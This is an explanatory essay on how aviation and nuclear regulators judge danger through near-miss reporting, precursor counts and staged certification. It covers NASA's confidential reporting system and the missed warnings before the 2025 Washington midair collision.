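# Near-Miss Reporting, Precursor Analysis and Staged Certification in Aviation and Nuclear Power

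## Why accidents are too rare to count, and what is counted instead

Airliners crash and reactor cores melt so rarely that people cannot tell from a count of accidents, in time to help, that a system has become more dangerous. Commercial aviation and nuclear power have therefore relied for decades on other ways of judging danger. In near-miss reporting, pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff describe events that could have ended in an accident. In precursor analysis, analysts calculate how close such events, or faults found in equipment, came to causing an accident. In staged certification, a regulator lets a system into use one step at a time and asks for evidence at every step.

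In the United States, three agencies share the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for civil aviation, approves aircraft designs and runs air traffic control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. It also requires their operators to report safety failures and keeps its own inspectors permanently at each plant (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them.

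### The vocabulary

A hazard is a condition or property of a system that can lead to harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An icy doorstep is a hazard whether or not anybody uses the door. The risk depends on how likely people are to slip on it, and on whether they would land on a lawn or at the bottom of a stone staircase. Salting the step lowers the probability of a fall, while a handrail may make slips less serious without making them less frequent.

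A near miss is an event that could have ended in an accident but did not. The textbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives an example from the Scottish railways: a driver overshot a station platform by one and a half coach lengths after the wheels slipped, perhaps on a dirty rail, and nobody was harmed. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident, which further failures would complete. People often use the two words interchangeably, and many events are both. But a precursor can exist without a near miss. A driver who runs a red light and meets no crossing traffic has had a near miss. A car parked in a garage with a slow brake fluid leak has not, but the leak is a precursor because one hard stop on a steep road would complete the path to an accident.

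Calling an event a precursor takes more knowledge than calling it a near miss, because someone must already have worked out how it could lead to an accident. For a reactor, that accident is damage to the core. Losing the outside electricity supply is a precursor because the plant then depends on emergency power to keep the core cool.

Exposure is the amount of operation behind a count of events, such as flight hours, engine-hours or reactor-years. Counts can mislead without it. One dented bumper in a month of driving is a much worse record than one in twenty years. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reproduces US rail figures for 1997 to 2000, when direct employees of the railroads suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, and contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries. The contractors had several times as many deaths per injury. The figures do not show whether their work was more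 dangerous, because the hours they worked are missing and they may also have been less willing to report an injury.

In staged certification, a regulator grants permission to operate in steps, and each step depends on evidence from tests or from the step before. Many countries license young drivers this way: first with a supervisor in the car, then alone under restrictions, then fully. A rollout can be gradual without being staged in this sense. A shop chain that opens one branch a year because it can't afford two doesn't use evidence from the first branch to decide whether the second is safe to open.

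### What a record without accidents can show

Suppose that a machine has run n times and has never failed. The probability of failure on each run, p, may still be well above zero. If the runs are independent and p stays constant, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a statistician rejects any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the solution of

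(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or no complications, for any series of more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 3%, which would be very high for many operations.

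Aviation works with far smaller probabilities. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells manufacturers how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. It calls a failure condition "catastrophic" if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. By the rule of three, showing this from flying alone would take 3 billion flight hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate them. If the failure happened once, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Manufacturers therefore support the figure by analysis, mostly by showing that several independent failures would have to coincide. How far testing could ever replace such analysis is disputed.

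The limit of one per billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition, and the FAA expressly says it is not a target for crashes. British regulators arrived at it in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That left an allowance of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Adding up the risk from every hazard to check it against this allowance proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. Confirming even the combined allowance from experience takes 30 million flight hours without such an accident, or ten years of flying by the imaginary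 fleet.

### The same change, seen through precursors

Besides showing that a system is safe, an operator has to notice when it becomes less safe. Suppose a fleet has a 1% chance of a fatal accident each year, and deteriorating maintenance raises that to 2%. The chance of a year without a fatal accident falls only from 99% to 98%, so one such year is almost no evidence of whether the risk has risen. It would take about 150 such years in a row to rule out the higher figure. A fatal accident would not settle the question either, since it is only twice as likely at the higher risk as at the lower.

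Now suppose that the same fleet has 12 precursors in an average year, and that the poor maintenance doubles them to 24. If precursors occur independently of one another, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary around their average. With an average of 12, the probability of 24 or more in a year is about 0.0015, or roughly one year in 700, so an analyst who sees 24 has good reason to reject bad luck as the explanation.

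| In one year | At the old rate | At the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | 99% | 98% |
| 24 or more precursors | 0.15% | 53% |
| 19 or more precursors | 4% | 87% |

The last row is closer to how a regulator might use such a count. A regulator that investigated whenever the year's total reached 19 would have a false alarm about once in 27 years, and would detect a real doubling within the first year seven times out of eight.

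Frequent events give more statistical power than rare ones only because there are more of them to count. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with small counts. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of work injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 5.66 for its true rate. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, that doubling is still well within chance.

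The comparison also requires exposure and willingness to report to stay the same. A fleet that flies twice as much should expect twice as many precursors. If a new manager persuades mechanics to write down everything they find, the count may double even in a fleet that is getting safer.

### Do small events foretell large ones?

The example also assumes that precursors and accidents rise together, with poor maintenance doubling both. In a real fleet, the additional events might be of a kind that never causes a crash, and a count of 24 would then be a false alarm, however unlikely it was to occur by chance. The opposite error is worse, because the risk of a crash could double through a sequence of failures that nobody has thought of while the count of known precursors stays at 12.

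Workplace safety specialists have argued over a version of this assumption since 1931, when H. W. Heinrich, an insurance company employee, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. The ratio, drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top, became one of the best-known diagrams in the field. Heinrich concluded that the harmless accidents mostly had the same causes as the serious ones. Many practitioners therefore set out to reduce small accidents and expected large ones to fall in proportion.

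Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found that the numbers stayed the same but the description of the accidents changed. In the first edition the 330 accidents "all have the same cause." In the second they were similar and of the same kind, and by the third they also involved the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes and mentioned no new data. His files are lost, so nobody can check what he counted. Manuele doubts that the data ever existed, because deriving the ratio from some 5,000 cases would have required records of more than 4,500 accidents without injury, which few firms in the 1920s would have kept. He also points out that, taken literally, the ratio gives a builder who steps backwards into an open shaft on the tenth floor ten chances in eleven of escaping injury.

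Heinrich's triangle is also hard to apply to airliners because the "major injuries" at its top were mostly far less serious than the loss of an aircraft. He defined a major injury as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation office, which covers nearly everything beyond first aid. The category included deaths, but by his own account the great majority of cases were not even fractures.

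Small and large accidents may still be connected even though Heinrich's numbers have been discredited, and the later evidence is mixed. Manuele cites US insurance figures in which claims of every size became rarer between 1999 and 2003, but the fall in claims above $50,000 was about a fifth of the fall in those under $2,000. This counts against the idea that the two move in proportion, but leaves room for a weaker link. Using 17 years of records, Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths. They report over 3 trillion worker-hours of data, which is hard to believe for a project with ten construction companies, since it would mean some 88 million full-time workers in each of those years. Their measure also leaves out near misses, including those that could have killed someone, so the result is better evidence about minor injuries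 than about precursors.

Yorio and Moore (2018) found that Heinrich's triangle exists, but only under some definitions of severity, according to an interview about the study in the trade magazine ISHN. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* used records from more than 25,000 mining establishments. When the researchers graded injuries by working days lost, the effect weakened steadily as the injuries became less severe. That pattern disappeared when they used the mining regulator's own categories. The weakening is roughly what one would expect if events close to a disaster carry information about it and trivial ones carry little.

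The ratio of small to large events matters less than whether they have the same causes. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* presents findings on both sides. Preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry suggested common causes, and a study of road traffic found that conflicts between vehicles were associated with accidents. But Wright's analysis of confidential reports from Scottish railway staff found that even minor events differed in their causes. Technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts, such as breaking a braking procedure. Management and organisational failings made up 30% and 54% respectively. A railway that studied only one of the two groups would have chosen the wrong repairs. However, Wright did not compare either group with actual accidents, so her figures don't show which minor events predict a crash.

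The case against counting is therefore strongest when the count includes every kind of incident. Most minor incidents may lie on no path to a major accident, so a total that includes them can fall for years while the danger grows. Manuele is hostile to the triangle, but he makes an exception for frequent accidents that involve a large source of energy, such as moving vehicles or live electrical equipment, because the same event could easily have killed someone. Reactor analysts are more selective. They keep only events on a modelled path to core damage, and they assign each a conditional core damage probability so that serious events count for more. This selection is only as good as the list of paths. Pilots and mechanics usually cannot tell whether a near miss lies on one of those paths, which is a reason to collect reports widely and sort them afterwards.

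## The Aviation Safety Reporting System: confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet, which was safe only on a later part of the approach. The plane hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board.

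Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered the error only after landing. The pilots reported the event to United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned all its other pilots. But *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that United had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines, including TWA.

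### The regulator's first attempt

The FAA responded by inviting pilots, controllers and anyone else to send it reports of hazards. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular that announced the scheme, waived discipline for everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

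The reports, however, went to an office at FAA headquarters, on a form with spaces for a name and a signature. People who wanted anonymity had to tick a box, and the FAA promised it only as far as the law allowed. In the same circular, the FAA acknowledged that people's willingness to report to its earlier programme for near midair collisions had depended largely on whether it could keep them anonymous.

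William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's scheme, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that it soon became obvious that people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive reports to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports instead. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976. NASA runs it with FAA funding.

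The FAA's scheme offered wider immunity than pilots have today but still met with distrust. This suggests pilots cared more about who received their reports than about how much immunity they got, although the scheme ran for only a year before NASA took over.

### One report, from form to database

NASA's *New Year's Resolutions* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, includes reports from both pilots of an airliner approaching Albany. Their instruments picked up a false signal, which showed the aircraft well above the correct descent path. The first officer, who was flying, descended to correct this and ended up too low. The pilots realised the mistake by looking outside, and the control tower also warned them. They landed normally. The captain reported that he was running a checklist and did not notice the descent begin.

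Each report starts as a form with an identification strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. More than 99% of reports now arrive electronically, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew permission to collect them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. The briefing also says that NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached.

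The analysts combine reports about the same event, such as those from a captain and first officer, into one record. They also choose which reports to analyze in detail. The rest receive only a broad category.

An analyst who has questions can telephone the reporter, but must do so before NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing, because NASA keeps no copy. The analyst also removes the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them. In the newsletter, some airports appear only as "ZZZ."

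Next, the analyst codes the report, labelling it with standard terms so that researchers can search for similar events. Some codes describe what contributed to the event, and others describe what Reynard calls the "recovery" factors, the reasons it ended as an incident and not an accident. At Albany these would presumably include the pilots' view of the ground and the warning from the tower. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

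At any stage, analysts who see a hazard can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it. They issue an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones, and they discuss selected cases with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. It also does not investigate, and Reynard writes that analysts may check a report only with the person who sent it. The recipient of an alert therefore has to find out whether the hazard is real.

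The system is cheap to run. NASA estimates that the processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or about $24 for each report it expects to receive.

### What the immunity covers

Reporters have two kinds of protection. The first limits what the FAA can do with a report. The FAA will not ask NASA for anything that could identify the people involved, and NASA will not release it. Since 1979 a federal regulation has also barred the FAA from using a report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

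The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. A pilot who has filed a report can then produce the returned strip and escape the penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current terms. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

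- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

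The waiver does not cover revocation, the outright loss of a certificate. It also excludes air traffic controllers who have their own reporting programme.

When NASA took over the reporting system, the FAA at first kept a broader waiver of penalties. It narrowed the waiver in July 1979 after a dispute about whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard believes the broader version would eventually have brought down both the waiver and the reporting system. He thinks such a system could conceivably succeed without any waiver, but not if the regulator could use the reports as evidence. The protection against that use appears to have held, as the FAA wrote in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

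### Does immunity shield carelessness?

A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude through inattention endangers other people, and filing a report afterwards does not make that flight any safer. Yet the waiver spares that pilot a suspension, while another pilot who made the same mistake but forgot to file may have to serve one. The waiver also gives the strongest reason to file to pilots who suspect they have already been caught.

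The waiver's conditions partly answer this objection. Someone whom the FAA has found in violation cannot use the waiver again for five years, so it does not protect a habitually careless pilot for long. Carelessness can also be too serious to count as inadvertent, which the waiver requires. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, upheld a finding that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. Shackelford considers the decision damaging to the programme, and pilots do have less reason to rely on it if they cannot tell in advance which mistakes qualify.

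The main argument for immunity is that punishment often leaves the cause of an error in place. If a chart is misleading, suspending the pilot who misread it does not help the next pilot who uses it. Reynard found that reporters admitted to human error in more than 70% of reports, often in detail. Few of them would probably have written the same account for the agency that could suspend them.

This argument is convincing when a chart, procedure or piece of equipment would mislead other people too. It is less convincing when the cause is inattention, because fear of a suspension might make pilots more careful. Reynard offers no evidence on whether the waiver has made them less careful. Critics worried about this could propose abolishing the waiver but keeping confidentiality, which Reynard says the system cannot do without.

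### Fifty years of reports

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million.

| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| First years | about 4,800 a year |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025 | up to about 126,000 (NASA's estimate) |

NASA based the last figure on reports received up to 1 September 2025 and describes it as the upper end of the range. It expected about 107,100 of that total, or 85%, to come from airlines, which forward reports their staff have already filed with the company.

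Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Some of the resulting fixes are small and easy to trace. In 2023 NASA issued an alert that the FAA's chart for pilots and its chart for controllers gave different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a radio beacon called Gipper. A pilot could have turned one way while the controller expected the other. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

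In the same year Los Angeles International Airport received an alert about confusing markings that an inspection against the standards would have missed. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but agreed that the markings might be hard to make out in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the closed pavement for pavement in use.

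NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) also credits the reports with considerable input to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. It says the reports also led airlines to change their term for the second pilot from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring," to make clear that this pilot has a job to do. The reports' influence on these broader changes is harder to judge than their influence on a corrected chart, and NASA is describing its own achievements.

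### Has it prevented accidents?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has probably prevented accidents, but nobody has measured this effect. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that the system had prevented accidents and saved lives, but conceded that a non-event cannot be documented. NASA's anniversary newsletter calls the number of prevented accidents "unknowable." Both assessments come from the people who ran the system.

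Comparing accident rates before and after 1976 would not show whether the reporting system reduced accidents, because too much else changed. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that sounds an alarm when the ground is too close. If fewer airliners then flew into mountains, the alarms may have been the reason. There is also no comparison group, since NASA opened the system to everyone in American aviation at once.

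There is much better evidence that the system helps correct individual hazards. In one case, someone reported that two charts disagreed, and the FAA confirmed the discrepancy and began correcting them. We can only guess whether the discrepancy would ever have caused a crash. When NASA asked for public comments in 2025, it received 640, overwhelmingly in support. The comments are good evidence that the system's users value it, but little evidence about its effect on accidents.

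Other fields have copied the design despite limited evidence that it works. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, health care and firefighting have their own versions, and a reporting exchange for artificial intelligence is also modeled on ASRS.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 10% of them, so NASA receives 100 reports. The next year they make only 800 errors but report 20%, and NASA receives 160. Reports have risen by 60% while errors have fallen by 20%. Dividing reports by flight hours doesn't solve this, because the share of errors reported is still unknown in both years.

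This share changes for reasons unrelated to safety. NASA (2013) counted 176 reporting programmes at 75 airlines that were sending it reports electronically, and it was continually adding more. Each new connection raises the number of reports even if nothing more goes wrong in the air. Pilots also have more reason to file within 10 days if they think a controller noticed their error. Controllers sent only 3% of the reports in February 2026, against 69% from pilots, but this doesn't mean that controllers see fewer hazards, because many have their own programme to report to.

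Almost any change in the total number of reports can be given a reassuring explanation. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to the reduction in flights during the pandemic. When they recovered in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture," as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a shared programme for business aviation, saw its monthly reports fall from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested safer flying, the season and a decline in reporting as possible explanations. Each of these explanations may be correct, but the total cannot warn of a problem if increases are always attributed to a healthier culture and decreases to safer flying.

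*The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. The reports can still establish the minimum number of times a problem has occurred. If the crews of 50 flights truthfully report confusion at the same taxiway, the confusion has occurred at least 50 times, and the airport can repaint the sign without knowing the true rate.

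### What airlines collect themselves

Many airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), normally under an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. Staff report to their own company and receive limited immunity from discipline. The company knows its own routes, training and aircraft, so it can investigate a report and design a remedy in ways that NASA cannot.

The company also has more to lose, and *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that an airline may suppress information that puts it in a bad light. It also warns that staff may hold back details about themselves or their colleagues. An airline that keeps its reports to itself recreates the situation of 1974, when United's pilots knew about the problem with the approach to Dulles and TWA's did not. The reports that airlines forward to NASA therefore matter, even though they make the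 national total harder to interpret.

Company programmes don't solve the problem of measuring rates either. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) found that altitude deviations and close encounters with other traffic together made up about 32% of its reports in each of three years. ACSF considers such data good enough to show where risk is concentrated, but not to "quantify how much actual risk has changed."

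Flight-data monitoring comes closer to doing that. Airlines routinely copy the data that their aircraft record, and software searches every flight for breaches of set limits, such as an approach that is too fast or too steep. Nobody has to decide to report anything, so the airline knows the number of events and the number of flights and can calculate a rate. However, the software finds only what it is programmed to look for, and it rarely reveals why something happened. At Albany it could have shown that the aircraft was low and whether other flights had been low at the same place, but not that the captain was busy with a checklist.

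The FAA and the industry pool information from many sources. In 2016 NASA described ASRS as one of 185 that they used to detect and monitor risk. With pooled data, analysts can see that several airlines are having the same trouble at the same airport, even if each has had it only once or twice.

Someone still has to analyze the near misses. In the most serious runway incursions, an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission and a collision is narrowly avoided or a significant possibility. The FAA reported nine of these for fiscal 2024, then announced a 44% rise for 2025, which would make 13. If the average were still nine, chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one year in eight, so analysts would also have to study the far more numerous minor incursions. But according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, the Transportation Department's inspector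 general concluded in March 2026 that the FAA "lacks an integrated approach for analyzing runway incursion data." The 2025 midair collision at Washington also followed near misses already in the FAA's data.

### Confidentiality against public access

NASA can publish its database because it first removes details that would identify the reporter. It withholds those details from requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act, using the exemptions for internal deliberations and personal privacy. After NASA returns the identification strip and destroys the original report, it has very little identifying information left to withhold.

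Airlines cannot easily make their own flight data anonymous. A description of a confusing sign is still useful without the airline's name, but flight records from one airport may reveal the airline through its routes and aircraft types. Airlines therefore share such data on the understanding that recipients will keep it confidential.

Airports find it difficult to promise confidentiality. Most large American airports belong to cities, counties or other public bodies, so journalists, lawyers and competitors can use public-records laws to request their documents. A witness told the US Senate in 2026 that these laws deter others from sharing safety information with airports, which therefore do not receive all of it. Yet airports are often the ones that can remove a hazard. Between 2014 and 2023, the condition and maintenance of airport facilities was the most common subject of NASA's alerts,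 with 389 of 1,556.

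## The 2025 midair collision at Washington: near misses recorded and not acted on

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport (DCA) in Washington. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River, and all 67 people on board died. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since 2001.

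Before the TWA crash of 1974, the warning about the approach to Dulles had not been shared outside one airline. By the time of the 2025 collision, the FAA already had the warnings in several databases, and its own controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route.

### The route and the runway

The jet's pilots had planned to land on runway 1, approaching from the south. About five minutes before the collision, the tower controller asked them to switch to runway 33, which meant circling to approach from the southeast, across the river's east bank. The helicopter was flying south along the same bank on Route 4, a charted helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet at that point.

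NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* warned in March 2025 that a helicopter over the bank at 200 feet would be only about 75 feet below an airplane on the correct descent path to runway 33. The gap would be even smaller if the helicopter strayed towards the runway or the airplane flew below that path.

In February 2026, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy presented the board's full analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It shows that the 75 feet of vertical separation was less than the errors the rules allowed. Army and FAA standards both let pilots stray up to 100 feet from their intended altitude, and the permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter could add up to more than 100 feet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably showed about 100 feet less, so its crew would have thought they were below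 the limit.

The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, but three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed staying under the published altitude would keep them clear of airplanes. Two of the four pilots interviewed from PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, did not know the helicopter routes existed.

In good weather, controllers relied mainly on visual separation, in which one pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had it in sight. At that distance the jet was one of five airplanes that appeared as points of light in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably identified the wrong one. Radio interference had also kept the crew from hearing the word "circling,"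 which might have alerted him that the jet would cross his route. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button at the same moment and blocked most of the message.

### What the counts measured

Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial flights made 944,179 takeoffs and landings at the airport. The NTSB's urgent report of March 2025 gave two counts of encounters between these flights and helicopters:

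- In 15,214 events, the aircraft were less than one nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically.
- In 85 of them, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Under the wider definition, there were 15,214 events in 944,179 operations, a rate of 1.6%, or about 13 events a day. The narrower definition gives about one event in 11,000 operations, or one every two weeks.

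The term "near misses," which Flying magazine applied to all 15,214 events in the larger count, is too strong for most of them. Two aircraft could be almost a mile apart, flying away from each other in clear view, and still be counted. But without visual separation, the rules for this airspace require at least 1.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. All the events fell short of both, so safety depended each time on somebody seeing the other aircraft.

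Press accounts also mixed up figures from different systems. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the first estimates came from ASIAS, the programme through which the FAA and airlines pool their safety data. Later estimates conflicted with them, so the NTSB set up a group to find out what each system had recorded.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Monthly average |
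|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, FAA software that flags risky traffic | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 390 |
| PDARS, an FAA system based on radar | Helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of an airplane | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 65.6 |
| PDARS | The same, within 500 feet | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 5.6 |
| Ground receivers | Airliner alarms telling pilots to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | Apr 2023 to Mar 2025 | 15 |
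| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 1.5 |

ARIA's average of 390 a month over 39 months gives 15,210, so the well-known figure almost certainly came from ARIA and reached the NTSB through ASIAS. The count of 85 closest events probably came the same way, since the NTSB published the two figures together. Those events are unrelated to the 85 voluntary reports in the last row, and the matching number is a coincidence.

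The 85 closest events average 2.2 a month, while PDARS recorded an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. A helicopter 450 feet directly below an airliner is within 500 feet of it, but is too far below to be one of the 85. The PDARS averages also don't fit the stated period of 86 months. At 5.6 a month, the 348 encounters recorded within 500 feet would take about 62 months. Some months of data may be missing.

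A rate per takeoff or landing also hides where the danger was. In the year before the accident, only 5% to 7% of airplanes landing towards the north used runway 33. The other flights enlarge the denominator but add no information about the crossing at Route 4. A better measure of exposure would count the times a helicopter was on that part of the route while an airplane was approaching runway 33.

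### Who knew about the danger

Controllers in the tower had recognised the problem more than a decade earlier. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. The controllers formed a working group on helicopters and proposed moving Route 4 or closing the part beside the airport. In later years they again recommended moving the route. Members of the group recalled that senior FAA managers gave them little explanation of why nothing changed.

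The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots", places where pilots should be especially alert, on the helicopter chart. Tower staff had identified one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for movements on the ground.

Other warnings reached the FAA and NASA:

- In July 2015 the Aviation Safety Reporting System received a report of a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to runway 33, the same combination as in 2025.
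- A contractor who checked the tower's compliance with the rules told its manager that he was worried about conflicts with the helicopter routes.
- In November 2024 a visiting inspection team heard a controller tell landing pilots that helicopters had them in sight, before the helicopter crews had said so.

FAA rules also required an annual review of every helicopter route chart. The agency could not produce a record of any review for Washington, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

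The Army knew much less. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident, and the Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Tracks from 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4, most of them probably military, show that 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and its own collision alarms, but had no access to the data in ARIA or PDARS.

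A helicopter can set off an alarm in an airliner without the helicopter's pilot ever finding out, and the FAA had no established process for telling the people involved. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights had contributed to such alarms. So at least some operators would probably have reduced the danger if someone had told them about the alarms.

### Events examined one at a time

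The FAA's air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had access to nearly all of this information. Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA automatically produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport for staff to review. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same event. An FAA safety manager acknowledged that two reviewers could disagree about whether a collision had been possible.

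A close pass under visual separation often broke no rule, so a reviewer could correctly find that everyone had complied and close the case. Reviewing cases one at a time would not reveal that the route itself was the problem. Someone had to compare where the events were happening. When the NTSB mapped the PDARS encounters after the accident, it found clusters in several places, including the site of the collision. The FAA already had the radar data but had not used it to track close encounters.

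The controllers identified the route and the place in their proposals years before the crash, without the benefit of hindsight. The cluster of close encounters, however, is easy to find once you know where the crash was. Other busy airports might have similar clusters, and the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter with which to compare them, so nobody could have told from the count alone whether 13 events a day was unusual.

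Reluctance to report was not the main problem at the tower. Controllers there said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, which received 520 reports relating to the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. Some other FAA staff feared retaliation, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. But even if fear suppressed some reports, the FAA had enough to act on.

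### How repeated success became misleading

Each close pass that ended without harm could seem to show that visual separation worked. Homendy testified that the controller expected the helicopter crew to keep clear because they had said they could see the jet. She said that because this arrangement had "repeatedly worked as expected," he was less likely to notice when it was failing, especially when busy.

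The absence of a collision in the 15,214 encounters is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each encounter had the same chance of ending in a collision, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on that chance of 3/15,214, or about one in 5,000. With about 4,700 encounters a year, that limit is compatible with almost one collision a year. The number of encounters doesn't affect the limit on the yearly risk, which depends only on how long the airport had gone without a collision. Even 30 years without one would only rule out a rate above about one every ten years.

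Most of the encounters were also easy. Airplanes usually headed for runway 1, to the right of a helicopter flying south on Route 4, and some Army pilots had never encountered an airplane landing on runway 33. A helicopter pilot who claimed to see an airplane without having found it would usually still be safe.

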